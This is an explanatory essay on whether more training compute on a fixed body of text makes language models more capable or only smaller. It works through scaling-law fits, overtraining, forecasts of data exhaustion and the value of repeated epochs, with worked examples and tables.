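# More compute on the same data: smarter models, or smaller models of equal ability?

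## The two claims and the terms they use

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Developers have made these models more capable mostly by training bigger ones on more text with more computing power ("compute"). The available compute is still growing fast, but the amount of text is hardly growing. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text, and next year will have ten times the compute but no new text. What can the developer gain from the extra compute?

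The developer could train a model ten times as large on the same text, or keep the size and go over the text ten times. It could train ten models and average their predictions (an ensemble). It could have a model rewrite the text and train on the rewritten versions too, or train one large model and use it to teach a small one. The result may be a model that can do things the old one could not. Or perhaps the old model had already learned nearly everything in those 200 billion tokens, and the extra compute only produces a smaller model that does the same work for less money.

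### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research group Epoch AI, gives a rule of thumb that an English token averages about 0.8 words. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training repeatedly adjusts in small steps to improve the model's predictions. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, N.

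Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, roughly 6 × N × D, where D is the number of tokens the model processes. For the developer above, this is 6 × 10 billion × 200 billion, or 1.2 × 10²² operations. An epoch is one full pass over the text. The unique data, U, is the number of tokens in the text, so D equals U times the number of epochs. Ten epochs with the old model and one epoch with a model ten times larger both take 1.2 × 10²³ operations. In the ten-epoch run, D rises to 2 trillion tokens while U stays at 200 billion.

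The score that training tries to lower is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the start of the sentence, look up the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over all the tokens. With invented probabilities for two models, A and B, the sum looks like this:

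| Next token | A: probability | A: −ln | B: probability | B: −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| **Loss (average)** | | **2.53** | | **2.00** |

Model B is the better predictor. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero, but people do not write predictably enough for that. The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) gives the example of a personal blog full of odd word choices, tangents and the names of the blogger's friends. Good models often predict difficult mathematics better than such a blog, because mathematicians write formulaically.

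Researchers measure loss on text held out of training, since a model can score well on familiar text by memorising it. A model is overfitting when its loss keeps falling on the training text but starts to rise on the held-out text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that extra compute can cause overfitting, using 200 million tokens of web text. Training for too many epochs raised the held-out loss, and so did using too many parameters. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

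Most of the argument concerns base models, the models that pretraining produces. Pretraining is the first long stage of training on text. Developers then adapt the base model with smaller curated datasets and feedback on its answers. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model.

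The dispute is about capability, but most experiments measure loss. Lower loss usually comes with greater capability, and Kim and colleagues found that their models with lower loss also did better on standard test questions. But this link may weaken at large scale. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* points out that a model can keep improving at predicting internet text overall while gaining very little on hard mathematics, because the internet contains so little of it.

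### How fast compute is outrunning text

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year and the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold a year. At those rates, five years would bring 16% more text and about a thousand times more compute. Epoch AI's newer *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year for the period since 2020.

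Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. The effective figure allows for training on the same text several times, which raised it by a factor of two to five. Without that allowance, the estimate is between 60 and 150 trillion unique tokens. In 2022, the same group had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They changed their minds partly because well-filtered web pages turned out to be as good as books and scientific papers, or better.

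The date when text runs out depends heavily on how small developers want their models to be. Compute-optimal training divides compute between model size and training tokens to get the lowest loss, which takes about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers overtrain, meaning they train a small model on far more tokens than that, because a small model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that compute-optimal training would leave enough text for the largest runs they expected in 2028. The text would last until 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of 5, and only until 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100.

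Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar date by a different argument in *Slowdown After 2028*, where he expects natural text to run out around 2029. He estimates that sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, need about 240 tokens for each parameter in use. A large sparse model in 2026 would need 400 trillion tokens. The makers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, two openly released models, disclosed datasets of 36 and 40 trillion. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, repeated text stays nearly as good as new text for about five passes, and five passes over a dataset of that size give at most 200 trillion tokens.

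Forecasters care about this question because much of what they expect from AI depends on continued gains from pretraining. Even Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which argues that shortages of text will not stop AI from speeding up its own development, judges that limited data already somewhat reduce the gains from scaling pretraining.

### The improvement view and the size view

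The improvement view is that using more compute on the same data still produces more capable models. In its strong form, compute is the only limit that matters in practice, so with good methods, each further multiplication of compute on the same text raises capability. In the weak form, the main effect of extra compute is greater capability, and the gains shrink but remain worthwhile through several tenfold increases in compute.

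The size view, in its strong form, is the claim that spending extra compute on the same data yields only smaller or cheaper models of equal capability. In the weak form, some extra compute raises capability a little at first, and compute added after that mostly makes models smaller and cheaper.

Let L*(U) be the lowest loss that any training method could reach from U tokens of unique data with unlimited compute. Kim and colleagues aim at essentially this quantity. People on both sides can accept that such a floor exists, since some of what people write is unpredictable, but they disagree about how far above it a competently trained model is. On the strong size view, the model's loss is already at L*(U) or negligibly above it. On either form of the improvement view, it is well above.

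Loss alone is an awkward measure of how far a model has improved, because it is hard to tell whether a drop from 3.0 to 2.9 is large. A better measure is data efficiency, which is how many times more data a reference method would need to reach the same loss. Suppose our developer spends the tenfold compute on the old 200 billion tokens and gets a loss that the old recipe would have reached with 400 billion. The data efficiency is then 2, and the extra compute has had the same effect as another 200 billion tokens. The weak size view predicts that data efficiency stays close to 1 however much compute is used, while the weak improvement view predicts that it keeps rising for a good while.

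The strong size view is the easiest of these claims to refute. One model would refute it by reaching a clearly lower held-out loss than any model trained on the same text with less compute, provided the models it is compared with were well tuned. Evidence against the strong improvement view would have to show the loss leveling off as compute grows, even with the best available methods. That evidence can never be quite final, because someone may later invent a better method.

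The size view also claims that compute can shrink a model without new text, and this claim could fail separately. Overtraining, the usual way to get a good small model, uses more tokens. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The data wall is important* argued that running out of text is therefore a much bigger problem for people who want cheap models than for people who want capable ones. In compute-optimal training, model size grows in step with the number of tokens, so doubling the tokens quadruples the compute. If repeated text is nearly as useful as new text, the commenter argued, a few passes over public data would be enough for a $100 billion training run. That condition is very uncertain, but the argument suggests that, contrary to a common assumption, a small model may be harder to get than a smarter one when the text is fixed.

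### What counts as the same data

"Unchanged data" can mean three things, and an experiment may support the improvement view under one meaning but be irrelevant to it under another.

- **The same text, seen once.** D equals U, and the extra compute has to go into something other than more tokens, normally a larger model.
- **The same text, processed in any number of ways.** The developer may repeat it, shuffle it, hide words for the model to guess, or train several models on it and average them.
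- **The same text, plus the outputs of models trained only on that text.** Distillation from such a model belongs here, as do rewritings that such a model produces.

The last of these adds no outside data, although it can appear to. When Kim and colleagues had a model of 300 million parameters teach a fresh model of identical design, the student learned from material that no person had written and ended with a lower loss than its teacher. The teacher's outputs derive entirely from the original tokens, the training procedure and some random numbers, so the student's gain came from computation.

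Text from a stronger outside model breaks the same-data condition, because that model learned from other data and its rewritings include some of what it learned. Graded tasks also break the condition. When a set of tests marks a model's program right or wrong, the marks add information that was not in the text. Expert demonstrations add new data too. Forethought mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and describes the start-up Mechanize, which turns real software into practice tasks for AI. A better model that results from any of these methods is not evidence for the improvement view, and neither is one that results from replacing poor web pages with good ones.

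### Who holds which view

Few people argue for the strong size view outright. James Betker, then at OpenAI, comes closest in a short blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023). He reported that, across the many generative models he had trained, nearly all those given the same dataset, enough parameters and enough time converged to the same point. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that the other choices affect only how efficiently compute is used to reach that point. Goedecke reports in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* that many AI researchers have been saying this for years, but he does not commit himself to it.

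Betker's examples were image generators of different designs that ended up producing the same pictures. They are evidence that a common end point exists, but they don't show whether today's language models have reached it. That depends on how much "enough" is. If it means a thousand times more parameters than anyone now trains, Betker's observation and the improvement view will both be true for a long time.

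In a research brief, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) makes a claim related to the size view but weaker. It compares the most expensive models with "meek" models trained on a fixed budget and the same kind of data, and argues that the meek models can come close to the most expensive ones as returns to compute diminish at the top. But this claim is about the gap between rich and poor developers, and it allows the leaders to keep improving slowly.

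Industry practice mostly suggests the size view, that more compute on the same data gives smaller models of equal ability. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that demand for AI products surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and running the models became so expensive that companies used their added training compute for more tokens instead of more parameters. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for instance, took far more compute to train than Llama 2 70B but is the same size. Because the added compute went into extra tokens, this history shows what developers wanted, but very little about what they could have achieved with the same data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* adds another reason for caution, crediting much of the progress of small models to better-chosen data.

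The same post compares a model to a telescope, an analogy that leans towards the improvement view. The model's size is the aperture, and the length of training or the amount of unique data is the exposure time. A wider aperture reveals finer detail even at the same exposure. The analogy is helpful, but it treats longer training and more unique data as one thing, and the dispute is over whether training again on old text can substitute for new text.

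Kim and colleagues defend the improvement view most carefully because they measure the improvement. They hold the text fixed, remove the limit on compute and estimate where the loss would end up. Villalobos and colleagues take a middle position. In their simple model, larger models on a fixed stock of text gain as much as ordinary scaling would give for up to a hundred times more compute, and then level off. Raschka uses losses that OpenAI published in 2026 to argue that pretraining has not plateaued, but the chart he relies on plots loss against date, so it cannot separate the effect of compute from that of new data.

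The boldest version comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024). In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he proposes training models with many trillions of parameters on small, diverse, heavily filtered datasets. He predicts that they would generalise far better than current models, in something like the way people do. This goes beyond the improvement view because it calls for less text rather than the same amount. Gwern labels his confidence in the idea "unlikely". Goedecke takes it seriously but notes two results that count against it. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest to train strong models on very little text, has produced no leap in generalisation in four years, and an experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model on restricted data produced no big jump either. Goedecke thinks Gwern would probably answer that all these models were far too small.

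## What the standard loss formula says when data are fixed

To predict how a planned model will do, researchers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many smaller training runs. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with one equation:

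L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The original constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Others have since corrected them and proposed better forms of the formula, but much of the later work still starts from the original.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite model, because even the best possible model with N parameters predicts less well than the perfect predictor. Doubling N shrinks this term by 21%. The term B/D^β is the loss added by limited training, and doubling D shrinks it by 18%.

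The last term covers two shortages. A model that has seen D tokens has seen only a sample of the language, and it has taken a limited number of training steps on that sample. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the term for a single pass over the text, so D equals U throughout and the formula can't separate the two shortages. The size view and the improvement view disagree about how much of the penalty comes from information missing from the text and how much from information the model failed to extract.

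### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had advised in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that developers with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Hoffmann's rule is to increase both about 3.2 times. If compute grows fourfold a year, the tokens needed double every year under Hoffmann's rule but grow by only about 45% a year under Kaplan's, which would leave few people worried about running out of text yet.

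Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions on academic subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Hoffmann's team suspected that Kaplan's team had gone wrong with the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it as training proceeds, and Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for short and long runs. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing one thing at a time. They tracked the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as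 C^a. On one dataset it started at 0.84. Counting the compute used by the model's last layer lowered it to 0.71, and shortening the warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Correcting the schedule that Hoffmann's team had blamed lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size gave 0.50, Hoffmann's value, even without lowering the learning rate during training.

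Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the gap to a related mistake. Kaplan's team left the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, out of its parameter count, though they make up a large share of a very small model. When Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate Kaplan's way of counting at Kaplan's model sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Both explanations attribute the gap to errors that matter in tiny models and fade in large ones, and both favour Hoffmann.

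Kaplan's paper also contains an early conjecture close to the strong size view. The team noticed that two of their trends would eventually contradict each other, because the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss that the data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of about 1.7. They suggested that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in natural language. But the contradiction arose because their rule let the data grow so slowly, and Hoffmann's rule largely removes it.

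### Holding the data fixed

If D is fixed, the last term is a constant, so as N grows the loss falls towards a floor of E + B/D^β. For 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used for its Llama 3 models, the 2022 constants give a data term of 410.7 / (15 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.084, and a floor of 1.774.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The two sets of constants give these losses for a single pass over the 15 trillion tokens:

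| Parameters | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.857 | 1.930 |
| 700 billion | 1.812 | 1.885 |
| 7 trillion | 1.791 | 1.865 |
| No limit (the floor) | 1.774 | 1.849 |

Each tenfold increase in model size removes a little over half of the remaining distance between the loss and its floor. With the 2022 constants, the first tenfold step lowers the loss by 0.045, the second by 0.021, and all later steps combined by at most 0.017. The loss never stops falling, but the gains soon become tiny, which is roughly what the weak improvement view predicts.

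Llama 3 gives some idea of how much a drop of 0.045 in loss matters, because Meta trained three sizes of model on about the same 15 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives MMLU scores of 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3% for the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and scores of 32.8%, 46.7% and 51.1% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Hoffmann's formula gives a drop in loss of 0.091 from 8 to 70 billion parameters and 0.038 from 70 to 405 billion. The largest model used about fifty times the compute of the smallest on similar text and was much more capable. Meta measured these scores after further training, in which it used the largest model to improve the smaller ones, so the gap between the base models may well have been wider.

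### How far the answer depends on the fit

Going from 70 billion to 7 trillion parameters lowers the loss by nearly the same amount in both fits, 0.066 with the 2022 constants and 0.065 with the refit. The fits differ more on how much additional text would help. The data term is 0.084 with the 2022 constants but only 0.032 with the refit. For the model with 70 billion parameters, the avoidable loss comes equally from the model's size and the lack of data under the 2022 constants, while 72% of it comes from size under the refit.

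The refit is probably the better guide. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and their constants fitted those runs much better than the originals. Most of the difference came from rounding in the published paper, mainly of β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rest came from the original fitting program, which stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, a mistake Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The original constants also imply that a model of Chinchilla's size needs about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with the other two methods Hoffmann's team used and with the ratio they chose for training Chinchilla.

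Even so, nobody knows the floor precisely. The refit's standard error for E alone is 0.03, almost half the drop in loss that the table shows for a hundredfold increase in model size. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula to their own models and got E = 0.17 using only runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. When they added their longest runs, E rose to 1.45. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws, that the choice of equation, the training setup and the optimisation method can each change the fitted law, and with it a study's conclusions.

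The formula is also least reliable for huge models trained on limited text, the case that matters most here. Hoffmann's largest model had 16 billion parameters, so the bottom rows of the table extrapolate far beyond the models tested. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their fit because the formula described them badly. The models in those runs had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar compute.

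The form of the equation may be part of the trouble. Hoffmann's formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so enlarging the model lowers the loss by the same amount however little text there is. Kaplan's formula couples the two, so the gain from size shrinks when data are scarce. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with Kaplan's coupling, and on one large set of runs the combined formula predicted the losses of larger models with about a third of the error of Hoffmann's. If the coupling is real, the table somewhat overstates how well giant models do.

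The formula may also be too pessimistic. Its floor applies to training in a single pass with ordinary settings, and L*(U), the lowest loss any method could reach, may be well below that floor. Kaplan's team had a similar reservation about their own fits, because they had not tried to improve regularisation, the methods that limit overfitting.

### A smaller model needs more tokens

In a single pass over fixed text D can't change, so all the extra compute has to go into N. (There is a minor exception. Some designs run the same parameters several times per token, and Kaplan and colleagues found that these did slightly better for their size, at a higher cost per parameter.)

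Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, now has ten times the compute. Training a model of 100 billion parameters for one pass over the same data lowers the predicted loss from 2.13 to 2.05 with the 2022 constants. The old model would need 3.8 times as much text to match the larger one, or about 10 times as much according to the refit. The data efficiency is therefore about 4 to 10, well above the value near 1 that the weak size view predicts.

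To get a smaller model of equal ability instead, the developer would have to move along a curve of equal loss, which joins all the combinations of N and D that give the same L. As N shrinks, the model term grows, so the data term has to shrink by the same amount. Starting from 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the numbers are:

| At the same loss | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
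| Tokens needed with 35 billion parameters | 45 trillion | about 420 trillion |
| Smallest possible model, with unlimited text | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |

Under the refit, halving the model without raising its loss would take about 28 times as many tokens, more than the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the effective stock of public text. The refit also implies that the model with 70 billion parameters could never match the one with 700 billion trained on 15 trillion tokens, because even with unlimited text its loss would level off at 1.899, and the larger model is already at 1.885.

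The extra tokens can be fresh text, repeated text (which helps less with each pass) or text produced by a teacher model. A single pass over fixed text provides no extra tokens, so more compute can make the model larger and better but can't make it smaller at equal loss. This is nearly the opposite of the strong size view.

### Why developers overtrain

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if the aim is the lowest training loss for a given training budget. A developer must also pay for inference, which means running the finished model for users.

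A model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token in training and 2N in use. If it trains on D tokens and users send and receive a total of D_inf tokens over its lifetime, the total compute is 6ND + 2ND_inf. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that minimize this total. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Serving that model would take 5.2 × 10²² operations. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters would take 2.8 × 10²², but it has to train on more text to be as good. Including the longer training, the smaller model uses 1.7 × 10²² fewer operations in total, a reduction of 17%.

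The savings in money can be greater than the savings in operations, because hardware often runs far below its capacity when a model generates text one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues calculated that, with 2 trillion tokens of use, training and running a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters takes 1.3% more operations than the equally good model that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest equally good model.

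Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. That is 75 times the compute-optimal amount for a model of that size, which *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) puts at about 200 billion tokens. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), Hoffmann's law would have suggested 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens for a similar compute budget. That model would have had a somewhat lower loss (1.92 against 1.95 with the 2022 constants), but it would have needed almost nine times as much compute per token to run.

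Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, the largest with 6 billion parameters, and went as far as 10,000 tokens per parameter with the smallest. The loss kept falling in every model, even the smallest. But it fell more slowly than formulas fitted to shorter runs predict, so the last tokens reduced the loss less than a developer relying on Hoffmann's constants would expect.

These results support the size view only as long as there is new text to train on. Sardana and colleagues never repeated a token, and describe their setting as "data rich" but short of compute. Developers are heading for the opposite situation. Overtraining shows that compute and new text together can replace parameters, but it doesn't show whether compute alone can.

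### Three years in which only the model grows

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, the estimate Kim and colleagues cite, and the dataset stays at 15 trillion tokens. After three years, compute is 64 times as large. A developer who starts with a 70-billion-parameter model can train one with 280 billion parameters after one year, 1.1 trillion after two and 4.5 trillion after three. With the 2022 constants, the loss falls from 1.857 to 1.826, then 1.807, then 1.794. Compute growth of fivefold a year, Epoch AI's newer estimate, would lower the final loss only to 1.790. Text growing at 3% a year would lower it by about another 0.002.

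The starting model determines how much the lack of text raises this developer's loss. The table compares the developer above with one who starts at 750 billion parameters, the compute-optimal size for 15 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. The last column gives the loss each could reach with the same compute and unlimited fresh text.

| Starting size and constants | Loss now | In three years, only N grows | In three years, text unlimited |
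|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, 2022 constants | 1.857 | 1.794 | 1.778 |
| 70 billion, 2024 refit | 1.930 | 1.868 | 1.866 |
| 750 billion, 2022 constants | 1.811 | 1.783 | 1.751 |
| 750 billion, 2024 refit | 1.884 | 1.857 | 1.849 |

The developer with the smaller model hardly needs new text. Enlarging the model without adding text achieves 80% of the possible three-year gain with the 2022 constants and 97% with the refit. Size alone helps this much because the model starts out heavily overtrained, with more than 200 tokens per parameter. After years of overtraining, developers can still improve their models by making them larger and training them on the text they already have.

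A developer who starts at the compute-optimal size has no such reserve and gets only 47% or 77% of the possible gain. Those figures are probably too high, because after three years the model would have 48 trillion parameters and about 0.3 tokens per parameter, a range where Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fails.

A developer who kept the model at 70 billion parameters and spent all the new compute on a single pass over more text would need 960 trillion tokens by the third year. That is about three times the estimated effective stock of public text.

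## Repeating the same text

A developer who has run out of new text can still raise D by training on the old text again. Repeated tokens are nearly as good as new ones for a few passes, but then their value falls. With ordinary training settings, more passes eventually make the model worse.

### From learning to memorising

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, so a single pass leaves a lot unlearned. On the second pass, the model still gets many of the same tokens wrong, and correcting those errors strengthens patterns that also hold in other text, such as grammar and common facts. After several passes, the remaining errors increasingly come from details found only in this text, such as a phone number or a typo. The model can lower its training loss further by memorizing these details, but doing so doesn't help it predict new text and can worsen predictions that used to be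 right.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models' loss on text they had trained on with their loss on unseen text. In models with 14 to 59 million parameters, the gap widened with more passes, and faster in the larger models, while the loss on unseen text was still falling. Heavier repetition was harmful. After 32 passes over 100 million tokens, a 472-million-parameter model's loss on unseen text was 3.8 times that of the same model trained on 3.2 billion fresh tokens, although its loss on the training text was still falling.

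### The discounted-data formula

Forecasters often assume that four or five passes over the same text are about as useful as fresh text. This figure comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025, first released in 2023). They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. At a fixed compute budget, up to four passes over the same text gave nearly the same loss as fresh text. With more passes, the value of added compute eventually fell to zero.

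They described this by replacing D in Hoffmann's formula with a smaller number, the effective data:

D_eff = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R\*))]

R is the number of epochs, and R\* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. The first repeat counts almost fully, and each later one counts for less. D_eff never exceeds U × (1 + R\*), however large R becomes.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) fitted R\* to Muennighoff's runs and got 23.8, then fitted it to its own runs and got 7.8. Four passes over the same text count as 3.8 passes over fresh text under the first fit and 3.5 under the second. The two fits are therefore close for light repetition, but they are far apart for heavy repetition. Sixteen passes count as 12 under the first and 7.6 under the second, and the limit for any number of passes is about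 25 under the first and about 9 under the second.

A more basic weakness of the formula is that it can't predict a rise in loss, which can happen in a real model. D_eff can't shrink, so the predicted loss can only fall or level off with more passes. Muennighoff and colleagues left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit, which hid the problem. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss. No discount on repeated tokens can reproduce that, because even worthless tokens would leave the predicted loss unchanged.

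### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong trained models of five sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, on web text. They trained each size at seven lengths, from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and split each length into 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes over the same text, for 175 runs in total. Runs with the same model size and training length differ only in how much of the text is unique.

To find what the extra passes gained, they asked how much fresh text a single pass would need to reach the same loss. Call that amount U_eq. The value of a repeated token is

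η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

η equals 1 if repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones and 0 if they are worthless. In one longer run, a model with 59 million parameters trained for two passes over 25 billion tokens and did as well as it would have in a single pass over 46.2 billion. The second pass was therefore worth 21.2 billion fresh tokens, so η was 21.2/25, or 0.85. The data efficiency, U_eq/U, was 46.2/25, or 1.85. The estimate of η is rough because the loss hardly changes with more data at this length, and an error of 0.002 in the measured loss could put η anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

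Across the grid, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. After the second epoch, the value depended on the number of training tokens per parameter. Over eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth nothing or less at 5 tokens per parameter, but about 0.65 of a fresh one at 300. Model size itself made little difference.

### What repetition costs

The cost of repetition, ΔL, is the loss of a repeated run minus the loss of the same model trained on equally many fresh tokens. Chai and Xiong measured loss in bits per byte, which spreads the prediction error over the bytes of the text (about one per letter in English) instead of over tokens. A difference of 0.01 bits per byte is roughly 0.03 in the loss per token used so far. They found that one quantity, z, accounted for nearly all the variation in cost:

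ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N / U

N here includes the embedding parameters. In words, z is the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter.

A model with 100 million parameters trained for four epochs on 500 million unique tokens has 5 unique tokens per parameter and three extra epochs, so z = 3/5 = 0.6. The loss penalty from repetition is then 0.0203 × 0.6^1.07, or 0.012 bits per byte. For comparison, doubling the fresh text from 1 to 2 billion tokens lowered the loss of a 59-million-parameter model by about 0.04. The example has 20 training tokens per parameter, the usual compute-optimal ratio, so its small penalty agrees with Muennighoff's finding that four epochs do little harm. With sixteen epochs, z rises to 3 and the penalty to 0.066.

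Since the exponent is close to 1, doubling the model size on the same text roughly doubles the penalty for each extra epoch, so the best number of epochs is lower for larger models. If the text grows in proportion to the model, the ratio of model size to text, N/U, stays the same, and so does the best number of epochs. That number was about four on web text for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

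The formula accounts for the number of tokens but not their content or order. Chai and Xiong found that showing each portion of the text many times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Repetition also did more harm with code than with prose. After sixteen epochs on 200 million unique tokens, a small model's loss was 0.16 above its lowest point on code but had not risen on books. Randomly splitting words into different tokens on each pass reduced the damage at eight or more epochs but did slight harm at four or fewer.

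### The critical epoch count

Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count, R_c, as the number of epochs at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one. Their measurements follow

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives four to six epochs at up to 20 training tokens per parameter and about eleven epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Longer training allows more repeats because, as unique text per parameter grows, the harm from repetition shrinks faster than the benefit of fresh text.

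The developer from the first section, with 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens and ten times the old compute, could train on the same text ten times. That is 200 training tokens per parameter, so R_c is 2.7 × 3.57, or 9.6, almost exactly the number of epochs. The 1.8 trillion repeated tokens are then worth about 0.9 trillion fresh ones. Adding the original 200 billion gives 1.1 trillion, a data efficiency of about 5.5. Spending the same compute on a model ten times larger gave a data efficiency of 4 to 10, depending on the constants. Repetition therefore looks about as good a use of the first tenfold increase in compute as a larger model, though this estimate extrapolates to a model nearly thirty times larger than any in the grid.

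### Where the gains run out

A developer with more than ten times the compute would have to divide it between model size and epochs. Chai and Xiong looked for the best split at each compute budget by adding their repetition term to a Hoffmann-style formula fitted to their own single-pass runs. The best split increased model size and epochs together, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute, which keeps D/N a little below its usual best value. With 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, close to the critical epoch count. Beyond that point, more compute raised the predicted loss however the developer divided it. With a billion unique tokens, the predicted loss was lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs.

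These are predictions from a fitted surface, and they cover only models of up to 361 million parameters with at least 5 training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong also trained larger models on a billion unique tokens. From their figures, the losses in bits per byte are as follows, with the lowest in each row in bold:

| Parameters | 1 epoch | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
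| 59 million | 1.134 | 1.093 | 1.067 | 1.051 | 1.044 | **1.040** |
| 127 million | 1.106 | 1.060 | 1.032 | 1.018 | **1.015** | 1.019 |
| 252 million | 1.084 | 1.035 | 1.007 | **0.999** | 1.008 | 1.028 |
| 511 million | 1.095 | 1.028 | 0.994 | **0.993** | 1.025 | 1.087 |
| 1 billion | 1.070 | 1.006 | **0.979** | 1.001 | 1.089 | 1.260 |
| 2 billion | 1.054 | 0.989 | **0.964** | 1.009 | 1.174 | 1.550 |

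The smallest model is still improving at 32 epochs. Every larger model reaches a minimum loss and then gets worse, and this happens earlier the larger the model is. The model with 2 billion parameters is best after about four epochs, and by sixteen it is worse than after one.

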